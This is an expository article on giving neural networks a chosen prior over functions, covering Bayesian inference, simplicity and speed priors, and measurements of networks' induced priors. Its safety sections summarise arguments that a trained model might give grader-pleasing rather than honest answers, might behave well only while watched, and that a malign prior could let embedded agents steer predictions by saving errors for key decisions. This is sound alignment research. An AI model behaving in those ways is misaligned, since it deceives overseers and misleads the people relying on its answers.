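# Giving a neural network a chosen prior: from a distribution over functions to a training procedure

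## What a prior over functions is and why someone would want to choose it

A prior over functions is a probability distribution over input-output rules that sets how plausible each rule is before any data arrive. Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* that a finite set of observations is compatible with infinitely many general rules, so a learner with no preference among them could not generalise to anything it had not seen. This preference is usually called inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner end up with one function rather than another when both fit the data equally well.

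A neural network has an inductive bias even if no one planned it. The bias comes from the network's architecture, starting weights and training procedure, and it rarely matches what the designer believes about the problem. Statisticians have worked on this mismatch since the early 1990s, mostly because they want predictions with trustworthy error bars. Since 2020, some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, have also treated it as a safety problem. Both groups start from a target prior, the prior over functions that the designer wants the network to have, and then need a way to make a trained network behave as if it had that prior.

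### From weights to functions

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. The input passes through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function, to each sum. The architecture is everything about the network except the values of the weights, including the number of layers, their widths, how they connect, and the activation function. For a fixed architecture, each setting w of the weights gives one function, f_w. Many different settings can give the same function.

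Ordinary training looks for a single good setting. A loss function L(w) measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones on the training data, and gradient descent lowers it by repeating a small step:

w ← w − η ∇L(w)

Here ∇L(w) is the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest, and η is the step size. On large datasets engineers use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a random subset of the data at each step. Training starts from random weights and ends at one setting of the weights.

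The Bayesian approach begins instead with a weight prior p(w), a probability distribution over all settings. A common choice draws every weight independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Drawing weights this way, again and again, and noting which function comes out each time produces a distribution over functions. This is the induced prior:

p(f) = ∫ 1[f_w = f] p(w) dw

The bracket equals 1 when the weights w compute the function f and 0 when they do not, so the probability of a function is the total prior probability of all the weight settings that compute it. (When outputs are continuous, any single function usually has probability zero, and the same integral applies to sets of functions, such as all those with a value between 0 and 1 at some input.)

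This integral depends on the architecture as much as on p(w). *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) notes that swapping one common activation function for another changes the distribution over functions, even when the depth, width and weight values stay the same. A designer usually can't guess the induced prior from the weight prior either. In *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning*, Tran, Rossi and colleagues (2020) drew random functions from networks of two, four and eight layers, all with mean-0, variance-1 Gaussian weights. As depth grew, the functions flattened towards horizontal lines. Someone who chose that weight prior for the eight-layer network because it looked neutral would be building in a strong belief that the output hardly depends on the input.

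### Updating on data

Three further quantities connect the prior to a prediction. The likelihood p(D | w) is the probability of the observed data D if the weights w are right. Bayes' rule combines it with the prior to give the posterior, the distribution over weights after the data have arrived:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The denominator p(D) is the average of the likelihood over the whole prior, and its name is the marginal likelihood, or evidence. To predict the output y at a new input x, a Bayesian then averages the predictions of all weight settings in proportion to their posterior probability. The result is the posterior predictive distribution:

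p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Both formulas also hold with functions in place of weights. The likelihood depends on w only through the function that w computes, so two weight priors that induce the same prior over functions give the same predictions, even if they differ as distributions over weights. This is the basic reason to choose a prior over functions rather than over weights.

### A worked example: OR or XOR

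Suppose an unknown function f takes two binary inputs and returns one binary output. There are four possible input pairs, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible functions. We observe without noise that f(0,0) = 0, f(0,1) = 1 and f(1,0) = 1. This leaves only OR, for which f(1,1) = 1, and XOR ("one or the other but not both"), for which f(1,1) = 0. What probability should a learner give to f(1,1) = 1?

Under a uniform prior, each of the 16 functions starts with probability 1/16. The likelihood is 1 for OR and XOR and 0 for the rest, so the evidence is 2/16, and OR and XOR each have posterior probability 1/2. OR outputs 1 on the fourth input and XOR outputs 0, so the probability of a 1 there is 1/2, the same as before the three observations. Under a uniform prior over all functions, every unobserved entry in a truth table of any size likewise remains equally likely to be 0 or 1.

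A simplicity prior, which favours functions with short descriptions, behaves differently. One such prior gives each function a probability proportional to 2^(−g), where g is the smallest number of AND, OR and NOT gates in a circuit that computes the function.

| Gates needed | Functions of the inputs x₁ and x₂ | 2^(−g) | Prior probability of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x₁; x₂ | 1 | 8/49 |
| 1 | NOT x₁; NOT x₂; AND; OR | 1/2 | 4/49 |
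| 2 | the two constants; NOT-AND; NOT-OR; "x₁ but not x₂"; "x₂ but not x₁"; the negations of these last two | 1/4 | 2/49 |
| 4 | XOR; its negation | 1/16 | 1/98 |

OR has a prior probability of 4/49 (8/98), and XOR has 1/98. The evidence is their sum, 9/98, so the posterior probability of OR is (8/98)/(9/98) = 8/9. The learner therefore now predicts f(1,1) = 1 with probability 8/9 from the same three observations.

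The figure depends on whether NOT gates are counted. A four-gate circuit for XOR computes x₁ OR x₂, computes x₁ AND x₂, negates the second result and joins the two with a final AND. Carmosino, Dang and Jackman (2025), in *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME*, study circuits both with NOT gates counted and with NOT gates free. When they are free, XOR of n inputs takes exactly 3(n − 1) gates, so XOR of two inputs takes three. The weight of XOR then rises from 1/16 to 1/8, and the probability that f(1,1) = 1 drops from 8/9 to 4/5. Anyone who asks for "the simplest function" has to settle such conventions first because they can change the answer.

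The smallest possible network is a single threshold unit, which outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive and 0 otherwise, where b is a weight attached to no input. The observation at (0,0) requires b ≤ 0. The other two require w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b > −b ≥ 0, and the unit must output 1 at (1,1). No setting of its weights computes XOR, so the unit predicts f(1,1) = 1 with probability 1 under any weight prior that gives the observations nonzero probability.

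The unit is small enough that we can work out its induced prior by hand. Suppose w₁, w₂ and b are drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The unit computes OR when −b is positive and both w₁ and w₂ exceed it. The three numbers −b, w₁ and w₂ are all positive with probability 1/8, and −b is then the smallest with probability 1/3, so OR has an induced prior probability of 1/24. Shrinking the variance of b towards zero raises this probability towards 1/8, three times its original value. But multiplying all three original standard deviations by a hundred leaves it at 1/24, because scaling the weights and bias together doesn't change the sign of the sum.

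### Three places where a network can miss the target

Someone who wants a network to answer 8/9 in this example can fail in three separate ways.

The architecture may be unable to represent the functions needed. If the true rule is XOR, no function the threshold unit can represent fits all four observations, and more data would not help. In *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, Wilson and Izmailov (2020) call the range of datasets to which a model gives nonzero probability its support, and they recommend making it wide enough to include anything the designer thinks possible, even if unlikely. A straight-line model has too little support, so when the true function is curved, its posterior grows more confident in a wrong answer as data accumulate. Larger networks mostly avoid this problem. With enough units, even one hidden layer can approximate any continuous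 function on a bounded region, although, as Arbel and colleagues note, the number of units may grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Designers sometimes restrict the support on purpose, for instance by using a network whose output cannot change when an image shifts sideways.

A prior over weights may give functions the wrong probabilities. A network with a hidden layer can compute both OR and XOR, but its induced prior need not make OR eight times as probable as XOR. Wilson and Izmailov illustrate the point with a chart of monthly airline passenger numbers and three possible models, a straight line, a cubic and a polynomial with ten thousand terms. Most audiences choose one of the small models for fear of overfitting. Wilson and Izmailov argue for the largest because it contains the other two as special cases, provided that the prior over its coefficients makes sensible curves likely.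 The number of parameters does not show whether that condition holds. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) reports that the default prior in real networks is far from uniform, with an extreme bias towards simple functions.

The optimiser may not follow the posterior. Gradient descent returns one weight setting, and Wilson and Izmailov describe ordinary training as Bayesian inference with the whole posterior replaced by a single spike. A network that settled on OR would predict f(1,1) = 1 and ignore the 1/9 probability of XOR. Little is lost if the posterior is a narrow peak, but it seldom is for large networks trained on limited data, because many different functions fit about equally well. The weight setting with the highest posterior density also need not compute the most probable function, since another function may have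 more total probability across a broad region of settings with slightly lower density. Which function gradient descent finds also depends on its starting point and path, so even the proportion of training runs that end at OR could differ from 8/9.

Choosing a good weight prior and making the training procedure use it are separate problems. Perfect Bayesian inference in a network with a badly chosen weight prior gives the exact posterior of the wrong prior, and even a perfect weight prior helps little if the training procedure ignores it.

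### Gaussian processes and KL divergence

Sixteen Boolean functions fit in a table. For functions of continuous inputs, a designer needs a more compact way to write down a target, and the most common is the Gaussian process. This is a prior over functions with a simple defining property: pick any finite set of inputs, and the function's values there have a joint Gaussian distribution. A mean function, often set to zero, gives the expected value at each input. A kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at x and x′, and so controls how strongly knowing one value informs the other. A popular kernel is the radial basis function, or RBF, kernel, which Tran and colleagues write for a single input as

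k(x, x′) = α² exp(−(x − x′)² / l²)

The amplitude α is the typical size of the function's values, and the lengthscale l sets how far the input must move before the value changes much.

Updating a Gaussian process takes only linear algebra. Fortuin (2021), in *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning*, gives the standard formulas for observations y with Gaussian noise of variance σ². With a zero mean function, the function's value at a new input x′ has a Gaussian posterior with

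mean = kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance = k(x′, x′) − kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹ k

where K is the matrix of kernel values among the observed inputs, k is the column of kernel values between them and x′, and I is the identity matrix. Suppose α = 1 and l = 1, and the only observation, free of noise, is f(0) = 2. At x′ = 0.5 the kernel value is 0.78, so the prediction is 1.56 with a standard deviation of 0.63. At x′ = 2 the kernel value is 0.02, and the prediction falls back to 0.04 with a standard deviation of almost exactly 1, as if nothing had been observed. Raise the lengthscale to 4, and the prediction at x′ = 2 becomes 1.56 with a standard deviation of 0.63.

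A designer can have an opinion about amplitude and lengthscale, but hardly about the variance of a weight in the fifth layer. Gaussian processes are also directly linked to networks through a classical result, recounted by Fortuin, that the induced prior of a network with one hidden layer and independent, finite-variance weights approaches a Gaussian process as the layer grows wider. Tran and colleagues use Gaussian processes as targets, but they call the choice essentially heuristic and know of no theory that makes such priors superior. The gate-counting prior above is not a Gaussian process, and neither are most beliefs about discrete rules or programs.

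To judge how close a network has come to its target, one needs a distance between probability distributions. The usual measure is the KL divergence:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(f) log [P(f) / Q(f)]

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and with natural logarithms it is the nat. Let P be the gate-counting posterior, 8/9 for OR and 1/9 for XOR, and let Q be the uniform one, 1/2 each. Then KL(P ‖ Q) is 0.50 bits, while KL(Q ‖ P) is 0.67 bits. If Q is instead the threshold unit's posterior, which gives XOR zero probability, KL(P ‖ Q) is infinite, while KL(Q ‖ P) is only 0.17 bits. A designer who uses KL divergence as a training objective therefore has to choose the order. KL(target ‖ network) is infinite if the network gives zero probability to any function that the target allows, whereas KL(network ‖ target) can stay finite.

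### Uncertainty as a reason for control

Neural networks tend to be overconfident. Arbel and colleagues name this among the limitations that led to Bayesian neural networks, and they mention medical diagnosis and credit scoring as areas where a wrong answer has serious consequences. Users want calibrated predictions, meaning that about 90% of predictions made with 90% confidence should turn out right. Averaging over the posterior helps because functions that agree on the training data often disagree elsewhere, and where they disagree, the average spreads its probability over several answers.

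How far it spreads depends on the prior. The threshold unit in the example above is fully Bayesian, yet its prediction is completely certain even for an input that was not in its data. Fortuin argues that researchers in Bayesian deep learning have too often defaulted to standard Gaussian weight priors because they believed these were uninformative. In high dimensions, these priors are highly informative. A million weights drawn from such a prior form a vector whose length is almost always within two or three units of 1,000, so the prior confines the weights to a thin spherical shell, although nobody has a reason to believe they belong there. Fortuin adds that with a badly chosen prior, the marginal likelihood can be misleading for comparing models, and Bayesian reasoning loses its classical guarantee of optimal decisions.

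Fortuin cites only indirect evidence that the common priors are bad. Bayesian neural networks often predict better after someone artificially sharpens their posterior, and in linear models a misspecified prior is known to make such sharpening necessary. Tran and colleagues argue that poor predictions must come from the prior or the likelihood, because the only other ingredient of Bayesian inference, Bayes' rule, follows from the axioms of probability. That reasoning is sound for exact inference, but nobody can compute the exact posterior of a real network, so the approximation could also be at fault. A better reason to choose the prior is Fortuin's observation that no learning method is best on every problem. It follows that no prior is either, and a default that suits images may be a poor one for medical records.

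### The argument from safety

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, argued in 2020 that fitting a neural network to data implicitly uses the wrong prior, and that this is a safety problem. He used the word "prior" loosely. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later exposition of his idea, equates this prior with the network's inductive bias, which is broader than the induced prior defined above because it includes the effects of training.

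*Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (Barnes, 2021) gives an invented example of a mild form of the problem. A network learns to name dog breeds from labelled photographs, and every husky in the training set is standing on snow. Two rules fit the training set equally well: a husky is a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog, or a husky is any picture with many white pixels in its lower half. A person finds the first rule far more plausible. A network's prior probably does not favour it, so the network may fail on huskies photographed on grass. This example has the same structure as OR and XOR, with the grass photographs as the fourth input.

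Christiano was concerned about questions whose answers nobody can check. Suppose people train a system to answer questions but can grade only some of the answers. The system could learn to answer accurately, or it could learn to give whatever answer will look best to the graders. Both policies give the same answers to questions that people can grade well. *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains the argument that the second policy may be much simpler, because it involves only things that people can verify. A bias towards simple functions would then select the second policy, and no one would notice from the training data.

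His other concern was that the function a network learns might itself pursue a goal. Many goals give a system a reason to predict well during training, and some of them may be simpler to specify than "predict accurately". A system with such a goal would perform well while poor predictions had consequences for it, and might stop once they didn't. Christiano had made a related argument about Solomonoff induction, an idealised and uncomputable form of prediction whose prior gives more weight to shorter programs. He argued that some short programs describe worlds containing intelligent agents with better priors, and that those agents could come to dominate the predictions and steer them. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, first rejected this argument and then came to think it was not obviously flawed. The agents' world would have to be simple, produce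 intelligent life early, have a lot of computing power and contain someone who cared about influencing other worlds, and Wyeth guessed that the prior is probably not malign "in practice". It is also uncertain whether the argument applies to any approximation that a real computer could run.

Christiano himself raised the objection that a wrong prior may only make networks need more data. If safe and unsafe systems are both neural networks, both need the extra data and neither gains an advantage. Theory gives this some support. A universal prior P, one broad enough to include every computable predictor, satisfies P(x) > c·Q(x) for any computable prior Q and every data sequence x, with a constant c that does not depend on x. Its total prediction loss in bits can therefore exceed that of Q by at most log₂(1/c), however long the sequence, so the difference becomes negligible with enough data.

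Christiano answered that the wrong prior harms a system that needs true answers to uncheckable questions, but not one whose goals never depend on such answers. The bound does not rule out this harm, because it counts errors only on outcomes that are eventually observed. If nobody ever observes f(1,1), a learner can be wrong about it for ever and the bound will not count the error. The dispute therefore depends on how often important questions resemble that fourth input, and on whether the unwanted rule really is the simpler one for a network. Christiano thought it unclear how serious the problem would be in practice, but considered it a large obstacle in theory. He preferred to address it directly, by having people judge which background assumptions are plausible and training the network on those judgements.

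## Writing the chosen prior in a form that training can use

A designer has to express the chosen prior in a form that the training procedure accepts, and different procedures accept different forms. Suppose the designer believes that blood pressure changes smoothly with age. The designer could express this belief as a kernel with a long lengthscale, a program that draws random smooth curves, or a formula that gives a curve a worse score the more it bends. The designer could also measure how far a network's predictions depart from a reference, in this case a straight line. If no formula can express the belief, doctors can still judge which of two curves is more plausible.

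| Form of the prior | What it allows | What it rules out | Training methods it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Exact predictions on small datasets; sample functions at any inputs | Beliefs that are not Gaussian, including most beliefs about discrete rules | Adjusting the weight prior or activation functions until the induced prior matches; penalising divergence from the Gaussian process |
| Program that draws functions or datasets | Any belief the designer can simulate, including mixtures of very different rules | Usually, looking up the probability of one particular function | Prior-data fitted networks, which learn to predict from many artificial datasets; pre-training the starting weights |
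| Score for a function or circuit | Comparing any two candidates | Cheap sampling; actual probabilities, unless the scores have a finite and known total | A regulariser, if the score changes smoothly with the weights; otherwise a search over candidates |
| Reference model | A preference for staying near a simpler model's predictions | Detailed beliefs about the function's shape | Bayesian inference over weights, with a prior on their scale |
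| Human judgements | Beliefs that nobody can write down as a formula | Very large numbers of queries; questions that people cannot assess | Training on people's ratings of background assumptions |

Converting one form into another is easy only in some directions. Drawing functions from a kernel takes a few lines of linear algebra, but computing a function's score from a sampling program usually means summing over every way the program could have produced that function, which is rarely feasible. A score may also depend on the training data. For example, the trace priors in *Training trace priors and speed priors* score a circuit by what its gates output on training examples. In *Better priors as a safety problem*, Christiano complains that networks generalise in ways people do not endorse. Human judgements are the natural form for a prior that addresses this, since people can often say what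 they endorse without being able to define it.

### Simplicity, speed and circuit priors

The best-known simplicity prior is Solomonoff's, which gives probabilities to strings of bits. It also applies to Boolean functions, because the output column of a truth table is a string. With the inputs in the order (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1), OR is 0111 and XOR is 0110. The earlier puzzle then becomes which bit follows 011.

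Fix a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, write the prior as

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

where the sum runs over the programs p that make the machine print x, possibly with more to follow, and |p| is the number of bits the machine has read by the time x is complete. Equivalently, M(x) is the probability that the output starts with x when fair coin flips supply the program. The probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x). The probabilities of 0 and 1 can add up to less than 1, because some programs print x and then run for ever in silence.

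Many introductions to Solomonoff induction score a hypothesis by 2^(−K), where K is the length of its shortest program. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* instead works directly with the sampling probability. A designer can therefore receive the same preference for simplicity as a sampler or as a score.

M is uncomputable and depends on the choice of universal machine. The usual replies are that computable approximations exist and that priors built on different machines converge as data accumulate. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that these replies are in tension, because someone who can compute only an approximation cannot simply apply a convergence result about the exact priors.

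Running time plays no part in M. A speed prior brings it in. Filan and colleagues propose

S(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x)

where t(p, x) is the number of steps that p takes to print x. Doubling the running time therefore costs as much as adding one bit to the program. An earlier speed prior, which Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 2002, is equivalent up to a constant factor to the same sum with 2^(−2|p|) in place of 2^(−|p|), so it charges twice as much for length.

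The difference can reverse the ranking of two programs. Suppose a 100-bit program that needs 2⁴⁰ steps and a 120-bit program that needs 2¹⁰ steps both fit the data. Under M, the shorter program has about a million times the weight of the faster one. Under the prior of Filan and colleagues, the faster program has 1,024 times the weight of the shorter one, while under Schmidhuber's, the shorter program has 1,024 times the weight of the faster one. A preference for fast programs therefore doesn't define a prior until someone specifies how to weigh program length against number of steps.

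Both speed priors are computable, but Filan and colleagues prove that neither is computable in polynomial time. They also prove that if a polynomial-time program generates the data without randomness, the number of errors made by a predictor based on either prior grows only logarithmically with the length of the data.

A circuit prior replaces programs with circuits. Wyeth and Sturtivant (2023), in *A Circuit Complexity Formulation of Algorithmic Information Theory*, build every circuit from NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1, and define

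μ(f) = Σ λ(c)

where the sum runs over all circuits c that compute the function f, and λ(c) is a probability that depends only on the number of gates in c. A circuit cannot run for ever, since evaluating it takes time proportional to its number of gates. The OR and XOR example scored each function by its smallest circuit alone, whereas here a function also gains probability from every other circuit that computes it.

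Using circuits avoids having to choose a Turing machine, but the result still depends on which gates are allowed. OR takes three NAND gates and XOR takes four, so scoring each function by its smallest NAND circuit lowers the probability of OR from the earlier 8/9 to 2/3.

Wyeth and Sturtivant also study a shortcut that predicts with the smallest circuit that fits the data so far. Except when equally small circuits give different predictions, each error means that the smallest fitting circuit must grow by at least one gate. The number of such errors therefore cannot exceed the number of gates in the smallest circuit for the true function. The predictor needs only a ranking of circuits, not probabilities, but finding the smallest circuit can require an enormous search.

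### Scores without a finite total

The circuit prior cannot give a circuit c with g gates the score λ(c) = 2^(−g), because the scores add up to infinity and no constant can rescale them to add up to 1. Wyeth and Sturtivant show that with m inputs there are at least (g + m)!/m! circuits of g gates. For two inputs and ten gates, that is about 240 million circuits. Each has a score of 1/1,024, so together they contribute at least 233,000 to the total, and larger sizes contribute even more. Scores of 10^(−g) or 1,000^(−g) also have an infinite total, because factorials eventually outgrow every exponential.

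The remedy is a second prior, ν(g), over the number of gates. One draws a size from ν and then picks uniformly among the circuits of that size:

λ(c) = ν(g) / (number of circuits with g gates)

Wyeth and Sturtivant had in mind ν(g) = 2^(−(g+1)), which gives size 0 probability 1/2, size 1 probability 1/4, size 2 probability 1/8, and so on. They have not shown that predictions are insensitive to ν, and they compare the freedom to choose ν to the freedom to choose a Turing machine in Solomonoff's theory.

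Programs would have a similar problem if every bit string counted as a program. There are 2ᴸ strings of length L, each with score 2^(−L), so each length would add 1 to the total, making it infinite. Solomonoff's definition avoids this problem because no program counted in M(x) is the beginning of another, and by the Kraft inequality the scores of any such set add up to at most 1.

Running time alone fails as well, because infinitely many Turing machines can differ only in instructions they never reach and so have the same running time. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger notes that a prior based on Turing machine time therefore needs something like a simplicity term, and adds that one based on circuit size does not. His claim about circuit size holds if each function receives only the score of its smallest circuit, because m binary inputs allow only finitely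 many functions. It also holds if size means the number of bits needed to write down the wiring in a suitable code. It does not hold if each circuit of size g receives weight 2^(−g) and the weights are summed over all circuits.

The infinite total doesn't matter for a regulariser or a search for the best-scoring circuit, because these only compare candidates and any common constant cancels. It does matter for averaging over the posterior. If one circuit fits a dataset, infinitely many do, and with the score 2^(−g) their total weight is also infinite, so the posterior doesn't exist.

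### Comparing predictions with a reference model

*Predictive Complexity Priors* (Nalisnick, Gordon and Hernández-Lobato, 2020) places a prior on how far the full network's predictions depart from those of a simpler reference model. For a network with l layers, the reference can be the same network with l − 1 layers.

Let τ be the variance of the weights in the extra layer. They use a residual network, in which each layer adds its output to its input, so at τ = 0 the extra layer changes nothing. For larger τ, they measure the departure as

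D(τ) = average of KL( p(y | x, w) ‖ p(y | x, w₀) )

where w₀ holds the reference weights and the average runs over a batch of inputs x and over weights w drawn with variance τ. The designer chooses a distribution q(D), which says how large a departure is plausible. A change of variables turns this into a prior on τ:

π(τ) = q(D(τ)) · |dD/dτ|

The derivative corrects for equal steps in τ producing unequal steps in D. Without it, π would not generally integrate to 1. The formula also requires each value of D to correspond to exactly one τ, which has been proved for a common class of networks.

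Let y = xβ plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, with β = 0 as the reference and β drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance τ. The KL divergence for a given β is x²β²/2, and averaging over β gives D(τ) = x²τ/2. Suppose the designer expects a departure of half a nat on average and chooses q(D) = 2e^(−2D). Changing variables from D to τ turns this belief about predictions into a prior on the weight variance, π(τ) = x²e^(−x²τ), whose mean is 1/x². The expected weight variance is 1 at x = 1 and 16 at x = 0.25, because a smaller input needs a larger weight to move the prediction equally far.

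The belief has to be coarse because D compares predictions one input at a time. D can limit how much a layer changes the output, but it cannot encode a preference for periodic curves over smooth ones. The change of variables is exact, but it sets only scale parameters such as τ, and the weights are still Gaussian once τ is fixed.

According to Nalisnick and colleagues, earlier ways of giving a network a prior over functions require an infinitely wide network, a divergence between random functions, or pre-training, whereas their prior fits into ordinary Bayesian inference over weights. The gains in their experiments were modest. Of seven regression datasets, their prior had the lowest error on three and tied on a fourth. In image classification from one or five examples per class, it had the highest accuracy in all four tests, but it led standard priors that shrink τ by only 0.2 to 1.0 percentage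 points, with reported uncertainties of about 1 to 2 points.

### What a prior meant for safety must do

A prior that is easy to use can still be the wrong one. Hubinger judges a prior meant for safety by whether it favours good models over bad ones, whether anyone can implement it competitively, and whether the models it favours generalise well. A typical bad model, like the grader-pleasing system described earlier, gives whatever answer a human would give.

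Solomonoff's prior can't be implemented because it is uncomputable. A smoothness kernel is easy to implement and often generalises well, but it gives no reason to expect honest answers over answers that merely look good. Hubinger doubts that speed priors can solve safety problems on their own, partly because a heavy enough penalty on running time favours lookup tables, which don't generalise to inputs outside the table.

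### The malign universal prior

Realising a broad enough target prior exactly might itself be dangerous. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* spells out the steps of Christiano's argument, outlined earlier. Because M ignores running time, a very short program can simulate an entire universe. Xu estimates that 10 to 1,000 bytes could specify both a universe in which intelligent life appears and a rule for reading bits out of it. Inhabitants who worked out their own physics could guess which places the simplest such rules read from. They could then write accurate predictions of our data there, gain weight as those predictions came true, and write a false one when somebody used M for an important decision.

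Their program matters only if it can compete with programs that simply describe our world. Xu thinks it could, because the inhabitants can ignore cases that do not interest them. He guesses that they would care about between one in a million and one in a billion universes, and one in a thousand decisions. Concentrating on those cases would multiply their weight by 10⁹ to 10¹², which is equivalent to shortening the program by 30 to 40 bits. The conclusion depends heavily on these guesses.

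Xu argues that a predictor that turns dishonest need not be longer than one that stays honest, because the program contains no instruction to turn dishonest and the inhabitants arrive at that plan by themselves. Xu also argues that civilisations with opposing aims would not necessarily cancel out, because weight falls exponentially with complexity, so a single simple universe might have most of the influence over a given decision.

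Wyeth writes in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* that he changed his mind because Solomonoff induction does not assume that it is running on a computer. A program that describes our world must use bits to specify a camera or a brain as the source of the observations, since they might have come from inside a star. Simulators interested only in decision makers do much of that selection themselves, so the program needs no extra bits for that part. Wyeth also thinks that a predictor that never saw interference would eventually learn to discount the simulators, but perhaps only after many years.

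In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, nostalgebraist questions whether the plan is feasible. The simulated inhabitants live in a computable universe, so they cannot compute M or simulate anyone who uses it. They could simulate people who use a practical approximation, but a practical method would favour fast programs, and a program that simulates a universe is slow. A commenter replied that manipulation needs much less than a full simulation. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess how it will weigh their advice without building a copy of the government. The two disagree about whether understanding a prior well enough to steer it takes much less computation than using it, and the question remains unsettled.

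How far the problem extends beyond M is also unclear. David Matolcsi, in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, argues that the problem does not depend on Solomonoff induction, giving the example of an honest superintelligent forecaster that begins to wonder whether it is in a simulation. A review beneath Xu's post argues that speed priors and neural networks could also be vulnerable if they combine a bias towards simple explanations with enough reasoning power. A prior over smooth curves or small truth tables does not have this problem, because none of its functions could contain a civilisation.

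A designer using a prior over programs could deliberately depart from the exact target by capping program length and running time. A commenter on Wyeth's post points out that such a capped prior keeps an error bound like Solomonoff's relative to any predictor within the caps. Another commenter replies that a program with its own goals could stay within a bound on total error by predicting well for years and saving its few permitted errors for the decisions it is trying to influence.

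## Measuring the prior that a network already has

After choosing a target prior, a designer needs to know how far it is from the prior the network induces by default. The induced prior is an integral over all weight settings. Nobody can evaluate it exactly for a network of useful size, but random sampling can estimate it without labels or training. The designer fixes the architecture, the weight distribution and a list of inputs, then repeatedly draws a full set of weights, runs the network on the inputs and records the outputs as a string. The share of draws that produce a given string estimates the prior probability of the function with those outputs.

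Very small networks make good tests of the code because their priors are known. The threshold unit from the OR and XOR example computes OR with probability 1/24 when w₁, w₂ and b all have mean 0 and variance 1. In 24,000 draws, OR should turn up about 1,000 times, with a standard deviation of 31. Without b, the number of inputs on which the unit outputs 1 is equally likely to take any of its possible values. With seven input bits, these are the 128 values from 0 to 127, since the all-zero input always gives 0. The function that always outputs 0 is the only one with a count of 0, so its probability is 1/128. A uniform prior over all functions of seven bits would give it 2^(−128), or about 3 × 10^(−39).

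Sampling can find only fairly common functions. In n draws, a function with probability p appears about np times, with a relative error of about 1/√(np). A hundred million draws therefore measure a probability of 10^(−6) to within about 10%, but will probably miss any particular function much rarer than 10^(−8). Almost all of the 2^128 functions of seven bits are rarer than that, so researchers also group the sampled functions by complexity and measure the probability of each group.

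### The seven-bit experiments

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, applied this method to networks that take seven bits and return one. Each function can be written as a string of 128 bits, one output for each possible input. Their main network had ten layers, 40 units in each hidden layer and the tanh activation function, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. It can compute any of the 2^128 possible functions if its weights are set suitably. They drew the weights 10⁸ times from a Gaussian and varied its standard deviation, σ_w, from 1 to 8.

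The length of the shortest program for a string is uncomputable, so the complexity measure K is instead based on Lempel-Ziv compression. It roughly counts the new patterns that appear when reading the string from left to right. A string of 128 zeros gets a very low score, and a random string usually gets a high one. The choice of measure seems not to matter much here, because K correlates well with other measures, such as the number of operations in a Boolean formula for the function.

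At σ_w = 1, the probability of a function falls roughly exponentially with its complexity:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

The constants a and b depend on the network and the complexity measure, but not on f. This is an upper limit, so a simple function can still be rare.

The bias matters because complex functions greatly outnumber simple ones. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability of about 2^(−K), the two factors cancel, and a random draw is about as likely to give a simple function as a complex one. Mingard and colleagues found such a nearly flat distribution over K at σ_w = 1. At σ_w = 8, they estimate that the simplest functions are still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but each has a probability of only about 3 × 10^(−14), and nearly all draws produce complex functions. The score 2^(−g) had an infinite total over circuits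 for a similar reason, because the number of circuits outweighed their small individual scores.

Starting from 1,000 random settings, they then trained the networks to zero error on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. There are 2^64 functions that fit the training data, and a learner that picks one uniformly does no better than chance. The networks with σ_w = 1 made far fewer test errors than those with σ_w = 8 when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex. On parity, where the output shows whether the number of 1s in the input is odd, a network can do worse than chance. Because σ_w also sets where training starts, the comparison doesn't fully separate the prior's effect from the optimiser's.

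Another test used 100 training inputs and discarded every solution above a chosen complexity. Once this cap exceeded the target's complexity, raising it further increased the uniform learner's error in proportion to the cap, but hardly changed the error of the networks with σ_w = 1, because their prior already made overly complex solutions unlikely.

*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), the preprint of the same work, describes similar tests on images. Mingard and colleagues trained fully connected tanh networks on 1,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and on 5,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10. Larger σ_w and more layers both increased the test error. To measure the prior, they recorded the labels that random ten-layer networks gave to 1,000 digits. They measured the complexity of each labelling by estimating how densely the boundaries between classes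 are packed. Raising σ_w from 1 to 2 made complex labellings much more likely.

In the journal's *Peer Review File*, one reviewer called the seven-bit setting extremely unrealistic and thought the title should refer only to ten-layer networks on seven Boolean variables. The researchers replied that making the network bigger changes nothing fundamental, and that infinitely wide networks give very similar posteriors. The image tests support their claim about the direction of the effect, but do not establish the exponential law for large image networks, where neither the full set of functions nor the likelihood can be computed.

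### Order and chaos

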